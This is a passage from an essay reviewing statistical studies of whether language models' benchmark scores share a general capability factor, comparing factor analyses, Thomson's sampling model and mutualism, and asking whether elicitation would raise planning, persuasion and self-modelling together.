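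Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used the widest range of tests, collecting public scores up to May 2026 for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, so they estimated the rest using different numbers of dimensions, and checked each version's predictions against known scores they had hidden. Predictions were most accurate with two dimensions and got worse with more. They call the score matrix effectively rank 2, which means that two numbers per model capture most of what can be predicted from it.

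They worried that the method might be copying scores from closely related models. So they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each one's other scores separately, using older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two dimensions still predicted best on a log-odds scale, like the one behind Epoch AI's index. On the raw percentages, one, two and three dimensions did about equally well, so the evidence for exactly two is weaker there.

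A second check used blocks of the table with no gaps. The first component explained 90% of the variance in a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, and 78% in a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks. Two components explained more than 90% in every block. Some blocks are tiny, so it isn't very surprising that two components explained 96% in one with only six models.

The larger of the two factors is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction and with fairly similar strength. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest on it, and Llama 3.2 1B scores lowest. Estimating the missing scores could have created some of this uniformity, since the estimates follow the pattern by construction. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the models' positions on the factor.

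The other factor separates long-context reading and coding from competition mathematics and long web searches. It doesn't order models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above GPT-5.5 on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it may be related to how much training a model had on each kind of task. The ages of the models and benchmarks could also play a part. The five benchmarks furthest towards the mathematics and search end include two contests from 2026, while the five models furthest towards the other end all came out between October 2024 and August 2025. The contrast may therefore rest on rather few direct comparisons.

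To test their final predictor, they hid half of each model's scores, which it recovered with a median error of 4.6 points. The predictor adds a two-dimensional correction to each model's own average, so it is somewhat more flexible than "two factors" suggests. Its error is close to the noise in the data. The table mixes developers' own figures with other people's, and running the same benchmark with different software can shift a score by more than five points. Noise of that size could easily hide a weak third dimension.

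Epoch AI has published simpler evidence, which involves no factor analysis. It calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the distances between them. Across 17 benchmarks the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give the last two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

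Spearman's check, applied roughly to these medians, gives 0.68/0.79, or 0.86, the same figure he got for Latin and French. So benchmarks in the same category seem to share something specific to that category, but not much. The medians are more trustworthy than any single pair of benchmarks, because some pairs have only five models in common, and even a correlation of 0.8 can easily be luck with so few.

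| Study | Models and tests | Method | Dimensions | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis, correlated factors | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Bifactor model | General factor plus one for knowledge and reading | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | Principal components | 3 | Nearly 80% for the first |
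| Holm and colleagues | 83 models, 8 Danish tasks | Principal components and factor analysis | 1 | 75% for the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks, 23.3% filled | Predicting hidden scores | 2 | Median error of 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 17 benchmarks, at least 5 shared models per pair | Rank correlations | Not estimated | Median correlation of 0.73 |

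### Why the figures differ

The percentages in the table measure different things, but we can put most of them on roughly the same scale. If $n$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the first principal component must take at least

$$\bar r + \frac{1 - \bar r}{n}$$

of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac this comes to 75%, compared with the 65.6% they report for a general factor that excludes residuals and the knowledge factor. For Haznitrama and colleagues, the published loadings imply a first component of about 77%. Ruan and colleagues have nearly 80%, and Holm and colleagues 75%. These four studies therefore agree much better than their headlines suggest. For Burnell and colleagues the minimum is 58%. Their largest factor has only 33% because they rotated the factors, which spreads the shared variance among the three so that each task belongs mainly to one.

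Holm and colleagues' factor analysis of eight tests produced eigenvalues of 5.9 and 0.3. Eight tests have a total variance of 8, so the main factor accounts for 74% of it. Their abstract gives 95% because they divided 5.9 by the sum of the factors' eigenvalues, 6.2. That is the main factor's share of the variance that the factors jointly explain, which leaves out everything specific to a single test. They calculated shares in the same way for four other sets of leaderboard scores and got between 77% and 97%. Shares calculated this way are not comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

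The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Across those five data sets, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis gave either one factor or two, and disagreed on two of the sets. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, parallel analysis kept a second factor that explained only 3% of the shared variance. That table has 2,859 rows, many of them for closely related models, so even slight regularities can pass the test.

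**Range of model quality.** The correlation between benchmarks depends on how much the models differ. For example, suppose ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.75 because of a single general factor. If the sample is then limited to a narrower band of models, so that the factor's standard deviation halves, the factor's variance falls from 0.75 to 0.19 while the residual variance stays at 0.25. The correlations drop to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.25), or 0.43, and the first principal component's share of the variance falls from 78% to 49%, even though the remaining models' scores are the same as before.

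Most of these studies cover models that differ widely in ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include models ranging from one with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on American history have a median of 79% and a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that many models were close to guessing while many others did well. Nearly any two tests will rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI makes the same point about models released years apart; one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. For a company comparing its current model with last month's, the correlations among similar models matter more, and they are probably lower.

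Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measure language modelling directly, which largely make up their second factor. Later studies mostly dropped such tasks, which may explain part of the change from three factors to one. Three of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used draw on the same set of elementary mathematics questions, and their two history tests correlate at 0.97, which gives mathematics and history extra weight.

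The general factor looks similar in most of the studies, but the second dimension varies with the tests used. Ilić and Gignac found knowledge and reading, Ruan and colleagues found mathematics and coding, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a contrast between coding and web search. Epoch AI's component analysis found a dimension that mostly distinguishes Claude models from others. If language models had a fixed second ability, it would probably appear more consistently across studies.

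Missing scores in these tables limit how many dimensions a study can detect. The gaps aren't random, because evaluators tend to run popular models on popular benchmarks. Each extra dimension requires estimating another number for every model and every benchmark, and with three quarters of the cells empty, the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the better-covered rows and columns, a table of 53 models and 53 benchmarks with almost half the cells filled, their median error fell to 3.8 points. Rank 2 is therefore the number of dimensions their data could support, and the models may well differ in more.

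Near-duplicate models don't seem to change the size of the general factor much. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models, using looser rules about what counted as a duplicate, and got very similar results. However, all three samples had already gone through a first round of removals, so the comparison doesn't show what the full list of 3,862 models would have given.

### Planning, persuasion and self-modelling in the test sets

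The older test sets barely cover the three abilities. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues tested models on questions, short problems, summaries and small programming exercises. A model can answer most of these without working out a sequence of actions and how each one changes the situation.

Newer benchmark sets include agent tasks, which come closer to testing planning. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks, two of which use such tasks: Terminal-Bench, where a model works in a computer's command line, and τ-bench, where it deals with a simulated customer. Their loadings are 0.83 and 0.82, so the general factor accounts for about 70% and 67% of the variation in their scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include 26 benchmarks for agents and tool use, among them Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI includes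 METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. All of these tasks also draw on other abilities, such as coding, so a high loading doesn't show that planning itself follows the general factor.

None of the 133 benchmarks measures persuasion. The closest are a few, such as Chatbot Arena, that measure which of two answers people or other models prefer, but the preferred answer may not be the one more likely to change someone's mind. None of the benchmarks tests self-modelling either. Several measure how often a model states falsehoods, and one checks whether it objects to nonsensical questions. Those results may depend partly on whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge, but they don't show whether it can predict its own behaviour or tell an evaluation from real use.

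This gap matters because a factor is not direct evidence about an ability that wasn't used to estimate it. Suppose an evaluator gave all 156 models in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues a persuasion test, and the scores were uncorrelated with those on its ten benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance would only fall from about 77% to 70%. The persuasion test would add an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Kaiser's rule requires more than 1, and parallel analysis would require more still with a sample of this size, so both would still keep one factor. The paper could still report a strong general factor across eleven benchmarks, even though that factor would not predict persuasion scores.

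The general factor might predict persuasion quite well. Ruan and colleagues had some success using components from standard benchmarks to predict scores on two sets of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and they correctly anticipated GPT-4's performance from weaker models. Programming ability mattered most to these predictions. The researchers could establish this only because they had agent scores to compare with the predictions. Haznitrama and colleagues found the opposite pattern for image matrices, at least among ten models. None of these studies has scores for persuasion or self-modelling, so the same comparison can't be made for those abilities.

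## Whether the factor is a cause or only a summary

Suppose that three companies each sell one language model, with these scores on two benchmarks:

| Company | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 30 |
| Medium | 60 | 50 |
| Large | 80 | 70 |

The scores correlate perfectly. Perhaps each model has a single underlying ability that drives both scores, and the large company's model has the most of it. Or perhaps coding and law have nothing in common, but customers want both, so every company pays to improve both and the large company can afford to pay more. The company's budget then takes the place of $g$ in the one-factor equation, which fits just as well. To find out which explanation is right, we would have to see what happens when the medium company spends more on coding alone. Its law score would rise if a single ability drives both, and stay at 50 if the company has to pay for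 each separately.

Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a developer can only raise the one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, improving each ability takes completely unrelated work. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, resembles the contingent world. Early large language models resemble the deep world, because they learned only to predict fairly uncurated web text yet overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

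Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because a second component in its data sets Claude models apart. Stronger evidence is that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, such as practice tasks for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if improving any one ability improved all the others. This isn't conclusive, though, since training on those tasks could still help with others.

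Psychologists have had much the same argument about human test scores for a century. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares a factor to both a temperature and an economic index. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index also rises and falls with the companies it covers, but it only summarises how they are doing. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most statistical models of human intelligence treat $g$ like a temperature. Some psychologists think it is more like an index, and they have worked out how the correlations between test scores could arise without $g$ causing them.

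### Thomson's independent elements

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component must have a positive weight on every test. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by a statistician, stresses that this follows from algebra, so the positive weights add no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. Its example is a table of ten measurements for different cars, in which two factors describe 83% of the variance. The larger factor is roughly the size of the car, since it goes up with weight, engine size, price and number of passengers. This factor summarizes the differences between cars well, but no part of a car corresponds to it.

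The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear even when every underlying ability is independent of every other. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 independent elements, each with a variance of 1. A test calls on a random 500 of them, and the score is their sum. Another test calls on its own random 500. On average the two tests share 250 elements, so

$$r = \frac{250}{\sqrt{500 \times 500}} = 0.5$$

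The tests in this example correlate only because they draw on some of the same elements. Nobody has a general ability, because a person who is strong on one element is no more likely to be strong on another.

More generally, suppose that there are $N$ elements and that tests $k$ and $l$ call on proportions $p_k$ and $p_l$ of them. Then

$$r_{kl} = \frac{p_k p_l N}{\sqrt{p_k N \times p_l N}} = \sqrt{p_k}\,\sqrt{p_l}$$

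which is the one-factor formula with $\sqrt{p_k}$ as the loading. A test that calls on 81% of the elements has a loading of 0.9, a test that calls on 49% has a loading of 0.7, and they correlate at 0.63. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, each test would have to call on about 73% of the elements.

*g, a Statistical Myth* simulates a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, many of which only one test uses. A single factor described 48% of the variance and passed a standard check that one factor was enough, although only three abilities were common to all the tests. That run was unusually favourable, as the average over 1,000 runs with fresh random draws was 29% of the variance. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both Thomson's model and Spearman's, and describes them as statistically indistinguishable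 even though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson never presented the model as an accurate description of the mind, and that it amounts to Spearman's idea from a different starting point. The objection has some merit, since a test's correlation with the sum of all 1,000 elements is also $\sqrt{p_k}$, so the general factor in Thomson's model is simply that sum. But no one can train the sum directly. Improving one element helps only the tests that use it.

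Other critics point out that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, which is surprising if most tests share so many elements. They also note that some very narrow tests have high loadings, even though such tests should draw on few elements. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. They think some overlap is unavoidable because probably no test can measure only one thing.

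That seems at least as true of language models. Most benchmarks require a model to read instructions, keep track of a passage and give its answer in the right format. An elicitation step that improves one of these skills would raise many scores together, much like the fixes for spurious failures that METR describes. It would improve persuasion only if persuading people requires the same skill.

### Abilities that help each other grow

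Van der Maas and colleagues favour an explanation called mutualism, in which each ability helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from explanations, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They borrow an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

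Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, $K_i$ is the level it would reach by itself, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

If two abilities would each reach 50 alone and $M$ is 0.3 in both directions, each ends up at 71.4. If better teaching then raises the limit of one ability from 50 to 60, that ability rises by 11.0 and the other by 3.3. Across many people whose two limits are independent and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 0.55. When many abilities all help one another equally, the model produces exactly the same covariances as a single factor with equal loadings.

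Mutualism predicts that strength in one ability speeds the growth of others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained the changes better than a general factor did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result with 227 children aged six to eight. Neither study intervened to change anyone's vocabulary, so a shared cause such as good schooling could still explain part of these gains.

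Something similar could happen while a language model is training. A model that already understands code may learn more from documents that mix code with mathematics. But once training ends, the model's parameters stay fixed, so its abilities can't improve each other through further learning. A new prompt or scaffold wouldn't cause mutualism. Post-training on one ability might, if the model also trained on material that could improve the others.

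### What language models have in common

The general factor in language models looks stronger than the one in people. Ilić and Gignac estimate that it accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. They suggest that the correlations are weaker in people partly because people get tired and lose concentration during long tests. Language models also differ from each other in ways that people don't.

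Some models are trained with far more computation than others, and a larger model trained on more text tends to do better at nearly everything. Kearns points out that the comprehension factor found by Burnell and colleagues correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, the number of parameters explained about 25% of the variance in the general factor.

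Krakauer observes that release date has a similar effect, because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Krakauer also mentions that models train on overlapping text from the internet. Identical training data couldn't explain why some models score higher than others, but a developer who filters the web more carefully gets better text on every subject, which would raise many scores together.

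Developers also train their models with popular benchmarks in mind. A company that prepares its model well for one of these benchmarks probably does so for the others. Giving every model the same preparation before testing would remove some of the correlation this creates between scores.

Of these causes, preparing for each benchmark separately matches Epoch AI's contingent world. Training computation is closer to the deep world, because one process improves many abilities. But a developer with a finished model can do little with this, because adding a scaffold doesn't change how much computation went into pretraining.

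### Krakauer's generations of models

Krakauer's study is the most direct attempt to remove the effect of time. Its main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each score's distance from that line. The trend accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores.

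After this correction, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. So newer models being better doesn't fully explain the general factor. But differences in training computation remain in the corrected scores, because a company may release a large and a small model on the same day. And if one underlying ability has driven progress over the years, the correction also removes much of its effect. The 77% is therefore consistent with both the deep world and the contingent one.

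Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened in newer models. This analysis leaves out GPQA Diamond and looks at each generation separately:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to specialisation, especially the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The evidence for this is weak because the groups are so small. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one in twenty runs with shuffled scores, and it would do so more often with only four models. The 64% is therefore poor evidence that the factor has weakened, or even that those four models share a factor at all.

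On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer thinks this divergence is real because the models in each group came out only months apart. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one about six, and scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year, so the time trend probably inflated the 92% more than the 77%. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which narrows the range of scores on the easier benchmarks and can by itself lower the correlations.

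Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, and the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks never fell below 90%. Haznitrama and colleagues didn't track their single factor over time, but its 75% share on ten harder benchmarks makes a collapse less plausible.

Krakauer relies more on a change in the first component's direction, meaning the relative weights of the five benchmarks. Adding DeepSeek V3 rotated this direction by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer interprets as models now handing procedural work to tools. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so the weights hardly changed. The result also depends heavily on that one model, and the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools.

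**Clusters in the residuals.** Krakauer removed the first component from the 19 models' scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models pay for strength in one area with weakness in another. However, arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average score. The five residuals $e_1, \dots, e_5$ must then add up to about zero for every model. If they all have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of $\bar r$, then

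$$\operatorname{Var}(e_1 + \dots + e_5) = 5 + 20\,\bar r = 0$$

and $\bar r$ is −0.25, whether or not the models make any trade-offs.

Individual pairs are more informative because they can differ from that average. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer describes the first pair as a reasoning cluster and the second as an execution cluster. When Krakauer removes only the time trend, which doesn't force any correlation to be negative, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.86 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.90, compared with only 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

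The clusters may be real, but they could also come from differences in the tests' difficulty. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, so they stop separating models once the models are strong enough. MATH and GPQA Diamond still separate those models but are worse at separating weak ones. Tests of similar difficulty would therefore correlate more strongly even if all of them measured one ability. The reasoning cluster also looks unstable, since its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle generations. Krakauer's permutation tests never supported keeping a second factor.

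### Separating size from ability

Kearns tries to remove the effect of model size instead of time, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores come from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's parameter count, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49%).

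Model size explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains after correcting for size. But parameter count is only a rough measure of training. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and correcting for size doesn't remove that difference.

Kearns then builds size into the factor analysis itself, in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. For a model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters, it can be written as

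$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad b_j = L f_j + e_j$$

The list $f_j$ contains the model's levels on five abilities. Each ability grows with size at its own rate, given by $w$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the ability levels that size doesn't explain. The scores $b_j$ depend on the abilities through the loadings $L$, and are on a scale that corrects for guessing and for levelling off near 0% and 100%. The errors $e_j$ are specific to individual subtasks.

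An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, which used a corrected scale and included model size, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a dominant factor. But another of Kearns's analyses used the corrected scale without size and found almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A general factor could still lie behind these five factors, as with the three factors of Burnell and colleagues.

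To test predictions, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask served to learn how it depended on those abilities, and Kearns then predicted the top 20%. The average squared errors, on the corrected scale, were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
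| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). About 70% of its average advantage comes from one subtask, which tests working out when events happened. Both methods did far better than size alone, so the other subtasks carry information about a model's ability that its parameter count doesn't. All 19 subtasks come from one collection and use multiple-choice questions, which makes this a fairly easy test of generalisation. Kearns also says the analysis can't establish what causes the scores.

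### The dispute over an IQ for AI

Some writers on AI safety reject the idea that AI has anything like an IQ. They point out that AI gained abilities in an order nobody would expect from people. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and later language models wrote fluent essays while miscounting the letters in a word. New models also repeatedly surprised researchers with what they could do. These writers argue that if AI had a general factor, we should have been able to predict which abilities would come next.

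Others reply that this standard is too strict for a general factor, which requires only that models better at one task tend to be better at others, not that abilities appear in a fixed order. If a larger model has several new abilities at once, that is evidence for a general factor, even if nobody predicted them. The studies of language models since 2023 support this reply because nearly all the correlations they found are positive. But the critics are right that a company couldn't use a high loading to predict when an ability will become dangerous.

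The critics also worry that people who believe in an AI IQ will become complacent, because they expect to see moderately dangerous systems before extremely dangerous ones. But a strong general factor could equally be a reason for caution, because abilities that rise together give less warning.

Another objection is that the correlations between people's abilities depend on human biology. Nearly all people have the same basic brain structure, with working vision, language and long-term memory. AI systems can lack any of these. A language model could get full marks on a written test about the rules of football and be unable to kick a ball. It also makes little sense to ask whether a language model is more intelligent than a self-driving car.

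This is a good reason not to apply human findings to AI in general, but it applies less to language models. Most of them have similar architectures and training methods, and much of their progress has come from more data and computation. Some defenders of the idea suggest that computation plays the role in AI that $g$ plays in people. The factor may still be narrower than the word "intelligence" implies. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because they would expect such intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

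### Observations that would tell the readings apart

More correlations of the same kind won't settle the question. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If a few factors drive many tests, all test-takers' expected scores should lie on one flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. In Thomson's model, they could fall anywhere if there are more elements than tests. Researchers could try this with language models by running each benchmark many times and averaging the scores to reduce the effect of chance. But the averages could also fall anywhere if models had a general factor plus a lasting strength or weakness on each benchmark, so the test could rule out only a very strict one-factor theory.

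Epoch AI proposes testing whether general capability correlates with scores on a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer has trained for. A strong correlation would favour the view that the factor is a cause and not only a summary, because no company would have trained for that ability separately. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which abilities count as unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

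The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a developer changes one ability of one model:

| Explanation of the correlations | If a developer improves coding alone |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every ability rises, in proportion to its loading |
| Separate abilities, each with its own budget | Only coding rises |
| Overlapping elements | Abilities that use the improved element rise |
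| Mutual help during growth | Other abilities rise later, with further training |

Kearns suggests altering the circuits linked to an ability. If disabling one circuit harmed every ability in proportion to how strongly that ability loads on the general factor, that would be good evidence for a single cause, provided the circuit didn't just handle something basic such as reading the question.

Research on education shows that even an intervention can be hard to interpret. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence suggests that schooling doesn't act directly on $g$. People who regard $g$ as a cause can conclude that schooling doesn't change it, while those who regard it as a by-product of narrower abilities would have expected this result, since they think schooling can only act on those abilities.

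The same disagreement could arise over a language model. If training on coding left law unchanged, someone who believes the factor is a cause could say that the model had only learned tricks for the coding test. To guard against this, researchers should check for improvement on unfamiliar coding tasks and state beforehand how much the law score should rise. For example, if both benchmarks have loadings of 15 points and a gain in the underlying ability alone raises the coding score by 10 points, it should also raise the law score by 10.

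## From differences between models to changes within one model

A developer who expects one improvement to lift planning, persuasion and self-modelling together is relying on three premises:

1. Models that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others.
2. They are better across the board because one shared factor contributes to all the abilities.
3. Better prompting, scaffolding or post-training raises a model's level on that factor.

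If all of these are true, elicitation raises every ability that the factor contributes to. The correlations across models are well established for ordinary benchmarks, but not for persuasion or self-modelling, and researchers still disagree about their cause. Even if a single ability lies behind every score, we would need separate evidence that elicitation improves it.

Differences in engine power cause cars to differ in acceleration, top speed and towing capacity. Better tyres also help a car accelerate, but they add no power, so its top speed stays about the same. Similarly, giving a language model a notebook might help it with long tasks and change nothing else.

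### Differences between people and changes within a person

Practised typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are correlated across typists. But a typist who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. Testing each typist once could not reveal this trade-off.

Intelligence research has the same problem. In the one-factor equation, each person has a single fixed value of $g$. A cause has to vary along with its effect, so a study that tests everyone once can show at most that differences in $g$ cause differences in scores between people. It can't show what would happen to one person's scores if their $g$ went up.

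Borsboom and two colleagues set out this position in 2003. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom discusses Weinberger's objection that a latent variable (one that researchers infer from scores, such as $g$) must act within individuals if it is a cause at all. Borsboom responds that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, anyone who calls the general factor in language models a cause is predicting what will happen when one model changes, which correlations between models haven't tested.

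For some variables, we can learn how a change would affect one person by comparing different people. Taller people can reach higher shelves, and a person who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as someone taller. We know this because we can change a person's height and see what they can reach.

For other variables the mismatch can be severe, because a factor model that fits a whole population may not fit most of the people in it. *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), by the psychologist Peter Molenaar, calls for a psychology of individuals. Molenaar and colleagues also simulated people whose scores followed different factor models, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on.

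In language models, too, nearly all benchmarks correlate positively across different models, but training a single model can raise one score while lowering another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 75.5% to 87.4%, while its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. When they added coding problems to the training, MATH-500 reached 88.3% and IFEval fell to 56.7%.

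### A test based on proportional gains

The one-factor equation makes a definite prediction about elicitation. Write it out for one model before and after the change, and subtract. The benchmark's average and loading stay the same, so the gain on ability $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \lambda_k\,\Delta g + \delta_k$$

where $\Delta g$ is the rise in the general factor and $\delta_k$ is the change in the residual. If the whole gain runs through the factor, every $\delta_k$ is zero apart from noise, and the gains are proportional to the loadings.

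Take three invented abilities, with scores in standard deviations, and suppose that a new scaffold raises $g$ by 0.5:

| Ability | Loading | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The observed gains count against the idea that the scaffold worked by raising the factor. Even the best-fitting value of $\Delta g$ by least squares, 0.45, overestimates the gain on B by 0.31 and underestimates the gain on C by 0.29. If repeating the tests typically changes a gain by 0.1, these errors are about three times the noise. Comparing only the average gains would not have revealed the mismatch, because the observed average is 0.37 and the predicted average is 0.40.

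Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it. These loadings are so similar that the predicted gains are nearly equal, and fixing a broken prompt could also raise all the scores about equally. To distinguish a rise in $g$ from a repaired prompt, researchers need at least one ability with a low loading. If its loading were 0.2, its score should rise by only 0.10 when $g$ rises by 0.5, whereas a repaired prompt might raise it as much as the others.

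The same improvement in log-odds takes a model from 50% to 62% on one benchmark and from 90% to 94% on another, so gains measured in percentage points can look disproportionate when they aren't. Researchers should also estimate the loadings from models similar to the one they are changing, because loadings depend on how much the models in the sample differ.

Two simpler checks don't require knowing the exact loadings. First, because the loadings are all positive, a rise in the factor alone can't lower any score, so a fall larger than the noise means that something else changed as well. Second, if training changes only the factor, the ratio between the gains on two abilities should be the same whichever ability the developer trains. For example, if training on coding raises coding and law scores by equal amounts, training on law should too.

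### Schooling and general ability

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, applied this reasoning to people. They used data on 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. At about 70, the participants took ten tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, and reported their years of full-time education.

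The ten tests all correlated positively, and parallel analysis found one factor. Years of education also correlated positively with every test. Ritchie and colleagues then compared three models, all of which allowed for intelligence at age 11:

- Education affects only $g$, which in turn affects all the tests.
- Education affects $g$ and also some tests directly.
- Education affects only particular tests, without changing $g$.

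The model in which education had no effect on $g$ fitted best. On the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, it was 19 points better than the model in which education worked only through $g$ and 10 points better than the mixed model. In the best-fitting model, education directly affects seven of the ten tests, with the largest effect on remembering stories. It has no direct effect on the other three, which test holding and reordering items in memory. If education had raised $g$, those three scores should have risen in proportion to their loadings on $g$.

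This evidence is limited because nobody assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, and the single test at 11 may not capture everything that led some of them to stay on. The model in which education works only through $g$ also fitted the data well, though less well than the alternatives. Stronger studies do suggest that schooling raises test scores. When Norway lengthened compulsory schooling at different times in different areas, each extra year added an estimated 3.7 IQ points. The extra schooling may have improved many separate skills, which would raise a total score even if $g$ stayed the same.

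The same could easily happen with a language model. If post-training raised scores on seven of ten benchmarks for seven separate reasons, the model would still score as more capable on Epoch AI's index. Its developer would be wrong to expect a gain on an eleventh ability that the training didn't cover.

### Size and instruction tuning on a leaderboard

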